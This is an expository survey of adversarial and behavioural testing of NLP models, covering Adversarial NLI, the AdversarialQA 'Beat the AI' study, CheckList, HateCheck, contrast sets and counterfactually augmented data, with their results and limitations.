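RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 92.6% on SNLI and 91.0% on MultiNLI but only 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three ANLI rounds. Later models improved slowly on round 3. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that large open models stayed at or below 70%. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six small and mid-sized open models in *The ROI of Small Examples*, and the models' best scores ranged from about 50 to 67 (F1 averaged over the three labels).

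The round 1 adversary scored zero on its own test set because that set contains only examples it got wrong. The adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 could have scored higher, since each example had to fool only one of several models. They scored 19.3% and 20.4%, well below chance, so the workers had mostly found weaknesses that the RoBERTa models shared.

Some of these weaknesses were specific to RoBERTa. When both models were trained on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round 1, whose examples had fooled BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, whose examples had fooled RoBERTa, it led BERT by less than a point, and XLNet did better than both. An adversarial test set therefore puts the model used to create it at a disadvantage, and scores on that set don't reliably rank that model against others.

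BERT best shows whether training on one round helps with the next, since it was the adversary only in round 1. With no ANLI training, it scored 28.8% on round 3. Adding round 1 data raised this to 29.3%, and adding round 2 data raised it to 33.4%, which is about chance. It reached 46.1% only after training on round 3 data as well. Training on the weaknesses writers found in the first two rounds thus helped BERT little with those they found in the third, though the new sources in round 3 may explain part of this.

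Training on ANLI did not reduce accuracy on the older benchmarks. Nie and colleagues reported new best results of 92.9% on SNLI and 91.0% on MultiNLI, compared with earlier bests of 91.6% and 90.2%. Their RoBERTa model scored 92.6% and 90.8% without the adversarial data, so that data accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

To compare training sets of equal size, the researchers replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI data with ANLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on the ANLI development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% on round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3. Its SNLI and MultiNLI scores changed by half a point or less. A model trained only on ANLI scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about the same as a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, which together have nearly six times as many examples. In samples of equal size, verified errors improved the model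 much more than unverified examples did, and in the later rounds a model trained on unverified examples scored no better than chance.

Nie and colleagues also used a set of stress tests, made up of sentence pairs that other researchers had built by rule to target particular weaknesses. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. Nie and colleagues also listed negation and word overlap among the areas that benefited, but their figures do not support this. On the matched versions of those tests, RoBERTa went from 61.9% to 62.2% on negation and from 67.9% to 67.4% on word overlap, so even after training on data from all three rounds, it still relied on one of the best-known shortcuts.

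### Clues that remained

If writing examples against a live model had removed the annotation artifacts, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis would score no better than chance. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored close to chance on the three rounds (33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2%), so the clues that give away labels in those older datasets did not help on ANLI.

However, ANLI's hypotheses also contained clues to the labels. When the hypothesis-only model also trained on ANLI and FEVER, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3. These scores are lower than its 71.4% on SNLI and 60.2% on MultiNLI, but still well above chance. The full RoBERTa model, which also received the context, scored only 2.6 points higher on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3.

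Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, that the test examples were very hard or that the training data was poor. They favoured the first because a model trained only on ANLI did well on MultiNLI. The selection of test examples also matters, since each one had fooled a model that read the context. The test sets therefore favour contexts that mislead such models, and a model that cannot see the context is not misled by them.

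Models trained on all the data did worse on examples from the test-only writers. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the full ANLI test set and 49.7% on these writers' examples. BERT scored 49.3% and 44.2%, and XLNet scored 55.1% and 52.0%. These gaps of three to five points are larger than many of the gaps between models, though Nie and colleagues called them negligible. They appeared only after training on ANLI. RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER scored 32.8% on the full set and 33.7% on the test-only writers' examples, so those examples were not harder to begin with. The models trained on ANLI had probably learned some of the regular writers' habits.

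### The inferences that fooled the models

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, classified all 3,200 examples in ANLI's development sets by hand to find out what the writers had exploited. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging the examples, using 40 tags in five main groups, and applied a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the right label. Many examples needed several kinds, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

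| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: outside facts, or what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numerical: dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic: word meanings, negation, comparison, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricky: word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reference: what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

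Examples in the largest group, reasoning, often depended on facts too obvious to state in the context. In one news report, a motorcyclist collided with a lamppost, and the worker wrote "The Lamppost was stationary." People judged this definitely correct, but the model predicted neutral.

Some examples combined several kinds of reasoning. One passage described the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders* and mentioned the 1978 film of the same name. The worker's hypothesis was "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." To see that this is true, a reader must realise that the name refers to two films, do two subtractions and know that the year is 2019, the only year in which the label was correct.

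Other examples depend on what a sentence implies. In one story, a man called Greg gave a survey all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The hypothesis was that he gave "some" of it. The writer and both checkers labeled this a contradiction, because "some" usually implies "not all" in conversation. The model chose entailment, which is correct in formal logic. ANLI counts such cases as verified model errors because the people agreed. Later researchers disputed a number of its labels.

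The share of numerical examples halved by round 3, probably because most of the new contexts contained fewer numbers. Williams and colleagues thought the adversaries might have learned from round 1 and become harder to fool with numbers, but their breakdown by source supports the simpler explanation. The opening lines of Wikipedia articles are full of dates, and 39.7% of all the Wikipedia examples needed numerical inference, compared with 17.2% of the news examples and 3.5% of the fiction. Combined with the figures for rounds 1 and 2, this implies a share of about 40% among the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, almost the same as in round 1.

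These percentages describe only the attacks that worked. Without a similar classification of the failed attempts, nobody can say how often each kind of attack succeeded. Dates, for example, might appear in 40% of verified errors because they fool the model easily or because writers think of them first and try them more often.

Williams and colleagues compared the difficulty of different kinds of inference by measuring the average probability that a model assigned to the correct label. A model that gave all three labels equal probability would score 0.33. Averaged over all the development sets, the RoBERTa adversary from round 3 scored 0.52 on numerical examples, 0.45 on reasoning and tricky examples, 0.44 on basic examples and 0.41 on reference examples. In 2020, they concluded that reference was the hardest group for the models they tested. Williams, Thrush and Kiela published a revised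 version of the study in 2022 with larger models, and tricky examples were now the hardest. The best model in that version, ALBERT, averaged 0.56 on tricky examples and between 0.61 and 0.64 on the other four groups. The differences are small and the ranking changes with the models, so the results do not support singling out one kind of inference as the main weakness.

The classification is also partly subjective. When a second expert tagged 300 of the examples, the two experts agreed 72% of the time on whether a main group applied, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for reasoning, the most common group, at 59%.

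In the 2022 version, predictions from RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT and a fourth model, BART, correlated with each other at 0.60 to 0.65, but with the correct labels at only 0.36 to 0.47. The models often made the same mistakes, even though workers had written against only one of the four designs. Nie and colleagues and Williams and colleagues suggested using more varied models as adversaries in future rounds. The ensembles in rounds 2 and 3 had protected against the quirks of a single training run, but they contained only RoBERTa models.

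## Reading questions written against three models of rising strength

Between the rounds of Adversarial NLI, the researchers changed the adversary, the limit on tries and the sources of text, so the effect of a stronger adversary is hard to isolate. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept the procedure fixed and changed only the adversary. Their team at University College London collected 36,000 extractive questions on SQuAD passages. Writers composed 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Each set has 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions, and the team released all three sets as AdversarialQA.

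The researchers trained the three adversary models only on SQuAD and did not update them during collection. BiDAF is the oldest of the three and lacks the pretraining on unlabelled text that BERT and RoBERTa received.

### The rules of the contest

A worker on Mechanical Turk read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model then selected an answer, and a program computed the F1 score between the two answers. If the score was above 40%, the model won and the worker had to revise the question or write another. Otherwise, the question entered the dataset.

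The threshold allows for harmless differences in where an answer begins and ends. If the worker marks "New York" and the model selects "New York City", F1 is 0.8 and the model wins. A very short answer can still produce an unfair result. If the worker marks one word and the model selects that word and three others, precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is exactly 0.4. This is not above the threshold, so the worker wins even though the model found the right place. Such cases were probably uncommon. On the test questions that had beaten them, the models' average F1 was between 0.05 and 0.06, so most of their answers had little or nothing in common with the worker's.

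Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five winning questions. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training exercise, 752 qualified. The researchers read a sample of each worker's tasks, checking 6 if the worker had done 10 and 11 if the worker had done 100. They threw out all work by the 99 people whose success rate in these checks fell below 80%.

At least three other people then answered every validation and test question. The researchers counted a question as answerable if one or more of these people gave the writer's answer, and removed the rest. This is a looser test than the majority vote in Adversarial NLI. They did not check the training questions this way, so those probably include more faulty ones.

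| Adversary | Adversary's F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Mean seconds per task | Answerable questions | F1 of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 552 | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 722 | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 686 | 82.63% | 73.7 |

RoBERTa's score on SQuAD was higher than any estimate of human performance there, yet workers beat it in 44% of their attempts. That rate is unverified and may include questions that other people could not answer. If the training questions were as answerable as the others, about 52 of every 100 attempts against BiDAF produced a question that beat the model and that someone else could answer, compared with 40 against BERT and 36 against RoBERTa.

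Tasks took about a third longer against BERT than against BiDAF, but slightly less time against RoBERTa than against BERT. Task time is only a rough measure of effort, because workers could hand in fewer than five questions. The whole project, including training and checks, cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

### Why the questions also became harder for people

The last column of the table gives the score of one randomly chosen checker for each test question, with unanswerable questions removed. This score is 4.8 points lower on the RoBERTa set than on the BiDAF set. Exact match is less regular, at 62.6, 63.9 and 58.7, but is also lowest on the RoBERTa set.

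This is partly because writers had to give up the easiest kind of question. Bartolo and colleagues classified 100 questions from each validation set by what a reader must do to answer them. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions and 8% of those in the BiDAF set. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in the three adversarial sets. Writers paraphrased more, and against stronger models they also wrote more questions that required outside knowledge or several steps to answer.

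One passage in the RoBERTa set describes the painter Tamara de Lempicka, who was born Maria Górska and married the lawyer Tadeusz Łempicki. The worker asked, "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" A reader must work out which of several people in the passage the question describes, then find her husband, then take the family name from his full name. A person can do this, but has more chances to make a mistake than with a question that repeats the passage's wording.

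Other questions are hard because of their wording. The samples from the BERT set on the AdversarialQA website include two questions about Kenya's 2010 constitution. In one, the worker calls the constitution "the radical divergence from the previous set of guidelines". The passage is simple, but the question is hard to decode. Another worker, given a passage about church conferences, asked "What is not in charge?"

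As in Adversarial NLI, faulty questions probably also make up a larger share of those that beat the model as the model improves. The fall in answerability from 87.95% to 82.63% fits this but does not prove it, because several non-experts can all miss a valid but difficult question. Bartolo and colleagues accepted that their check would discard some good questions, and noted that stronger models make it harder to separate a question's quality from its difficulty.

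The scoring also adds a little to the measured difficulty. Answers grew from an average of 2.6 words in SQuAD to 3.2 in the set written against RoBERTa, and two people are more likely to disagree about where a longer answer ends.

### The same model with another random seed

Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary on the same data with a new random seed, which also changed the order of the training examples. They then tested the retrained model on the questions that had beaten the original, on which the original's exact-match score was necessarily zero.

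A copy of BERT answered 18.6% of the BERT test questions exactly, a copy of RoBERTa answered 16.2% of the RoBERTa questions, and a copy of BiDAF answered 12.2% of the BiDAF questions. The BERT copy had an F1 score of 29.6, compared with 5.3 for the original. Across ten new seeds, BERT copies again averaged about 19% exact answers.

The copies were no better than the original model. Each made errors of its own, but nobody had searched for them. Nearly a fifth of the questions in the BERT set thus caught errors specific to one training run, while a second run also got the rest wrong, at least by exact match. A model that scores 30 F1 on this set may therefore be no better than BERT. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models as the adversary, as Nie and colleagues had done from their second round on.

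Other work found the same instability on tests not built against a particular model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reported that copies of BERT with similar scores on an ordinary test set differed widely in how well they generalised. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) also repeated the pretraining. Pairs of its models agreed on over 90% of ordinary test examples for nearly every task tested, but accuracy on the HANS examples where shortcuts mislead varied by nearly 20 points with the pretraining seed. Adversarial questions are the kind on which copies of a model disagree most, so chance affects the results more than an ordinary benchmark would suggest.

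### What a weak adversary's questions taught a strong model

BiDAF was obsolete by 2020, but questions written to beat it were still useful for improving RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 39.9 F1 on the RoBERTa test set after training on the 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on the 10,000 written against RoBERTa.

These two figures come from the revised version of *Beat the AI*. The first version, from February 2020, gives 36.0 and 38.9, which show the same pattern. The table below shows the F1 scores from the first version. Each row is a model trained on 10,000 questions from one source. The ordinary SQuAD questions are about the same passages as the adversarial ones.

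| Model | Training questions | SQuAD test | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD | 83.6 | 50.3 | 26.5 | 21.2 |
| BERT | Against BiDAF | 81.6 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 44.2 |
| BERT | Against BERT | 75.2 | 57.8 | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| BERT | Against RoBERTa | 71.8 | 50.9 | 44.9 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 83.7 | 55.4 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | Against BiDAF | 80.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 36.0 |
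| RoBERTa | Against BERT | 74.1 | 58.0 | 45.6 | 34.6 |
| RoBERTa | Against RoBERTa | 71.4 | 53.5 | 48.6 | 38.9 |

Training on the questions written against the weakest adversary gave BERT its best results on all three adversarial tests, including the one aimed at BERT. It gave RoBERTa its best results on two of the three.

Much of the apparent gain comes from changing the random seed. The original RoBERTa adversary scored 5.9 F1 on its own test set, and a model trained on the adversarial questions scored 39.9, which is 34 points higher. But a copy of the adversary trained only on SQuAD with a different seed scored 27.3, so the adversarial questions account for about 13 points of the gain. That is still substantial, especially since the copy was trained on nearly nine times as many questions as the model that scored 39.9.

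BiDAF learned almost nothing from the new data. After training on the questions written against it, it scored 12.9 F1 on the corresponding test set, compared with 15.1 after training on the same number of ordinary questions. Its score on SQuAD fell from 54.6 to 22.1. The hard questions had patterns that BERT and RoBERTa could learn but BiDAF could not, so the value of adversarial data depends on the model that trains on it.

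The benefit extended to DROP, whose question writers had also worked against BiDAF. On DROP questions with single-span answers, BERT scored 31.3 F1 after training on ordinary questions and 51.5 after training on the BiDAF set. Bartolo and colleagues pointed to comparison questions, such as "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?" These made up 60% of their DROP sample and 11% of their BiDAF sample, but only 1% of their BERT sample and 3% of their RoBERTa sample. On Natural Questions, which was collected without an adversary, the score rose only from 69.5 to 71.0.

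The comparison with SQuAD has a weakness, because different people wrote the SQuAD questions years earlier under different instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues later removed this weakness in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning writers to work with or without an adversary.

### The loss on ordinary questions

The SQuAD column of the table shows lower scores after training on questions written against stronger models. In the revised version, RoBERTa scored 82.8 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions after training on 10,000 of them, and 72.1 after training on the questions written against RoBERTa. Training on the BiDAF set rather than on SQuAD lowered scores only slightly, by 2.0 points for BERT and 3.3 for RoBERTa in the first version. All these SQuAD scores are lower than the usual published ones because the researchers allowed only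 one reference answer per question. BERT also scored lower on Natural Questions after training on the RoBERTa set (63.8) than after training on the BiDAF set (71.0).

Bartolo and colleagues thought that a stronger adversary leads writers to ask questions less like those in SQuAD, which fits their classification of the questions. They also allowed that BERT and RoBERTa might be poor at learning from data designed to beat them, and that a better model would learn more from it. Another possible cause is that the training questions were not checked. If about 17% of those written against RoBERTa had answers that no checker would have given, a model trained only on that set would learn some errors.

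Adding ordinary data removed the loss for RoBERTa and BERT. The researchers combined the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions with each adversarial set in turn, so ordinary questions outnumbered adversarial ones by almost nine to one. RoBERTa scored 86.8 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD alone and 87.5 when the questions written against RoBERTa were added. BERT rose from 84.0 to 85.2, while BiDAF fell slightly, from 71.9 to 69.6.

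Adding SQuAD also changed which adversarial set was most useful. Trained on this mixed data, RoBERTa scored 42.8 on the RoBERTa test set with the BiDAF questions, 44.4 with the BERT questions and 47.2 with the RoBERTa questions. The mixture with the RoBERTa questions was also the best of the three for RoBERTa on the other two adversarial test sets. Bartolo and colleagues suspected that a model trained only on the hardest questions fits their peculiarities too closely, and that ordinary questions counteract this. BERT gained no such advantage from the RoBERTa questions, so collecting questions against a newer model may be worth the extra effort mainly when that same model is the one to be improved.

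### The BiDAF questions begin to age

Researchers still use AdversarialQA as a test. *No Mean Feat* (Feldman and Artzi, 2025) included 1,000 of its questions in a test suite for methods that compress long texts before a model reads them. Today's chat models are difficult to compare with the systems of 2020 because they answer in sentences, and each extra word lowers their F1 score. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) collected 3,000 such answers to questions from five datasets, including AdversarialQA, and found that F1 matched human judgments of correctness only 28.5% of the time.

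The models in *Beat the AI* all answered by selecting a span of text, so their scores are comparable. Bartolo and colleagues already saw a risk that questions written against weaker models would become outdated. Even without adversarial training, RoBERTa scored 64.9 F1 on the test questions written against BiDAF, where BiDAF had scored 5.5. RoBERTa reached 73.2 when its training data also included the questions written against it, close to the 78.5 of a single human reader. The same model was 14 points behind people on the BERT set and 26 points behind on the RoBERTa set, though the last gap is partly because that set was selected for questions RoBERTa had answered incorrectly.

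## CheckList and the testing of single behaviours

In adversarial collection, the errors found depend on what the writers happen to try. Three months after the first version of *Beat the AI*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. With this method, testers instead decide in advance what a model should be able to do and test each ability separately. CheckList is based on behavioural, or black-box, testing in software engineering, which checks a program's outputs against its requirements without looking at the code. Because it needs only a model's answers, the same tests can run on a research model and on a commercial service whose workings are secret.

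### Capabilities and test types

A CheckList user fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested ten to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. Each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. A sentiment model, which rates texts as positive, negative or neutral, should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative.
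- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. If a tweet to an airline mentions Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should leave the rating as it was.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs from the same model, so they work on unlabelled texts. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on real tweets to airlines and ignored changes of 0.1 or less in the model's score.

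Part of the grid for Google's sentiment service appears below. Each number is the percentage of cases that failed, and a dash marks a cell the researchers left empty.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0 | 16.2 | 34.6 |
| Names | 0.0 | 20.8 | – |
| Negation | 76.4 | – | – |

The row for names shows why one type of test is not enough. Google's service made no mistakes on the simple sentences, but its rating of about a fifth of the real tweets changed when the researchers swapped one place name for another.

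### How one template becomes many cases

The 76.4% in the table comes from a template, a sentence with slots: "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose that the tester lists two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). A program combines every entry with every other, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences:

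| Food | Flight | Service |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't love the food. | I didn't love the flight. | I didn't love the service. |
| I didn't like the food. | I didn't like the flight. | I didn't like the service. |
| I can't say I love the food. | I can't say I love the flight. | I can't say I love the service. |
| I can't say I like the food. | I can't say I like the flight. | I can't say I like the service. |

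The tester chooses the label "negative" once, and it applies to all twelve sentences. Adding one more verb produces six more sentences, and ten entries per slot would produce 1,000. The variety matters because a model may correctly classify sentences with "didn't" but misclassify those with "can't say I".

Thinking of words for the slots is tedious, so the CheckList software hides a word and gets suggestions from RoBERTa, a language model. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists. In 2020, testers could already use a language model to help write tests, though only one word at a time. AdaTest, a later tool, uses a language model to generate whole test sentences.

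### Failures in products and in models above human accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each failed.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
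| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

All three services failed nearly every time when the negation came at the end of the sentence. The two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, did better than the services on almost every test that did not call for a neutral answer, even though they had trained only on film reviews and the companies recommended their services for social media. The film reviews had only positive and negative labels, so BERT and RoBERTa had never learned to answer "neutral", and their failures in the last row are weak evidence of how they handle "not".

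Models had already outscored the crowd workers in GLUE's human baseline at identifying duplicate Quora questions, with BERT scoring 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3%. Yet in a test with pairs such as a question about eating before 10pm and one about eating after 10pm, BERT labelled 98.0% of the pairs as the same question. RoBERTa failed every case in two tests with opposite right answers, so a single bias towards "same" or "different" cannot explain both results. It labelled "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different questions, and "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as the same question.

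In extractive question answering, a larger BERT model that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD was tested on short passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is." Asked who the doctor was, it wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the man and woman were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%. For "secretary" the pattern reversed, and it wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. An average SQuAD score would not reveal this, because it does not separate questions by the sex of the people in them.

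### Two user studies

To find out whether other people could use the method, Ribeiro and colleagues first approached the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already had benchmarks for negation and emojis, and had made many fixes in response to years of customer complaints. In a session of about five hours, its members thought of some 30 tests and, with the researchers' help, ran about 20. Some covered cases the researchers had missed, such as the hashtag "#IHateYou" and the indirect complaint "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and said it would adopt CheckList.

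Ribeiro and colleagues do not say how many of these bugs there were. No comparison team spent five hours testing in its usual way, so some of the bugs might have turned up in any session of that length. Ribeiro also worked at Microsoft, in its research division.

The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language technology, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing how well BERT detected duplicate questions. Six had no guidance, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template software. All wrote only minimum functionality tests, then rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. The table gives averages per person with the reported spread, and serious bugs are those rated 3 or higher.

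| | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198.0 ± 96 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Serious bugs | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

The list accounts for most of the difference. People without it tested mainly typos and vocabulary, and never tested negation or the order of events. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain of 3.3 serious bugs from the list is about four times its standard error, which is convincing even with six people per group. The further gain of 0.7 from templates is smaller than its standard error and could be chance. Templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40, but we can't tell from this study whether that uncovered more bugs.

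Participants rated the bugs they found themselves, which might have inflated the ratings for groups with more elaborate tools, but a new person who rated the bugs afterwards gave nearly identical totals. A more serious limitation is that everyone tested the same model on the same task, and the list came from researchers who had already found this model weak on most of its entries. The study also does not show which approach finds more problems for the same effort, because nobody in it tried to fool the model under the rules of Adversarial NLI. The two approaches also count different things, since a bug in this study is a whole kind of sentence and a verified error in Adversarial NLI is a single example.

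### Hateful sentences and their harmless counterparts

The value of such a suite depends on who chooses the behaviours it tests. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. The finished suite has 3,728 cases, divided into 18 tests of hateful content and 11 of harmless content that resembles it. Five trained annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all others from the same template.

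Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage that each labelled correctly.

| Cases | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
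| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Condemnations that quote hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective recognised most hate speech but also flagged nearly all the sentences that deny a hateful statement. A platform that relied on it would have removed many of the posts that the interviewees wanted to protect. SiftNinja correctly allowed 96.2% of the negated hate, but it also let through 91% of the hateful cases. Pairing each harmless sentence with a hateful one makes it possible to detect a model that gives the same answer to everything.

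Templates also make groups easy to compare, because the sentences differ only in the group they name. The first BERT model recognised 34.9% of cases about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages.

### Small edits that change the answer

HateCheck's pairs follow an idea that two other groups had applied to existing datasets. Both groups edited real examples just enough to change the correct answer, so that a model relying on a feature the edit left unchanged would wrongly give the old answer.

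In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, usually the researchers who had built the dataset, to do the editing. In one example, an astronaut followed a normal progression "once" she was picked by NASA. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right.

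Across ten datasets, scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The largest fall was on DROP, the dataset of questions about numbers and dates, where a leading model went from 79.9 F1 to 54.2 and was consistent on 39.0% of sets. Consistency is a demanding measure, since a model must get every example in a set right. But the edited examples were not much harder for people. When the researchers tested one another on four datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

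Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing so that the examples would not reflect one model's quirks, as some of the questions in *Beat the AI* did. Most edits took only one to three minutes, so an expert could make 1,000 in roughly 17 to 50 hours, though edits for grammatical analysis took 15 minutes each. Workers on Adversarial NLI averaged nearly five minutes per example, but that figure counts only examples verified to have fooled a model, and many of the expert edits did not fool one.

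Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave similar work to crowd workers and used the results for training as well as testing. Workers rewrote film reviews to reverse the opinion, changing nothing else. One changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. When trained only on original reviews, a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network, scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on rewritten ones, little better than guessing. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.5% and 92.0%. BERT's accuracy fell much less when it was trained only on original reviews, from 87.4% to 82.2%.

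BERT also did badly on SNLI, scoring 72.2% on ordinary pairs and 39.7% on pairs whose premise a worker had rewritten to change the label. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs instead of 1,670 raised the scores to 90.4% and 54.3% but widened the gap. Rewritten examples helped more on the rewritten premises. With 8,300 training pairs, BERT scored 64.6% on those premises when the training set included rewritten pairs and 44.6% when it had only ordinary ones, though including rewritten pairs lowered its score on SNLI itself by about four points.

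In sentiment analysis, the gains carried over to other sources. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training on originals and rewrites, and 80.0% after training on the same number of examples, all originals. The study cost $10,778, and workers earned 65 cents per rewrite.

However, the rewrites had their own artifacts. A classifier that only counts words, trained on rewritten reviews, scored 91.2% on other rewritten reviews but 58.3% on originals. Workers had apparently used a limited set of words to reverse the reviews. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) considered minimal edits too simplistic and had a language model make looser rewrites. In some settings, training on these produced better sentiment classifiers than training on the human rewrites.

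### How much a pass or a failure shows

Template sentences are artificial. Few passengers write "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", so a 100% failure rate on such sentences doesn't show how often customers will encounter the error. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of film-review sentences containing negation, although it failed most cases in several negation tests. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that accuracy on the original dataset can mislead. The same figures also suggest that the constructions in their tests are uncommon in real reviews.

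Passing a CheckList test shows even less than failing one. All three commercial services rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, while BERT always rated them as negative when the identity term was "black", "gay", "lesbian" or "atheist". Ribeiro and colleagues warned that the services had only avoided a very crude form of unfairness. Gardner and colleagues describe tests of this kind as having "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a weakness but cannot establish an ability.

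Results also vary with the choice of template. RoBERTa failed 34.4% of the before-and-after questions about eating at night, but none about a person's life before and after "becoming an agent". A tester who had written only the second template would have concluded that RoBERTa understood the distinction. A test can also have many cases but few distinct sentences. The first test in HateCheck has 140 cases but only about 20 distinct sentences, each repeated for seven groups. Kiela and colleagues objected that specialised test sets of this kind often give unstable results and lack statistical power.

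A suite's list of behaviours limits which failures it can find. HateCheck leaves out anything that depends on a conversation. It also leaves out humour, because the interviewees and earlier researchers did not agree on which jokes are hateful. An adversarial writer can test behaviours that nobody planned to cover, as did the worker who wrote that a lamppost was stationary.

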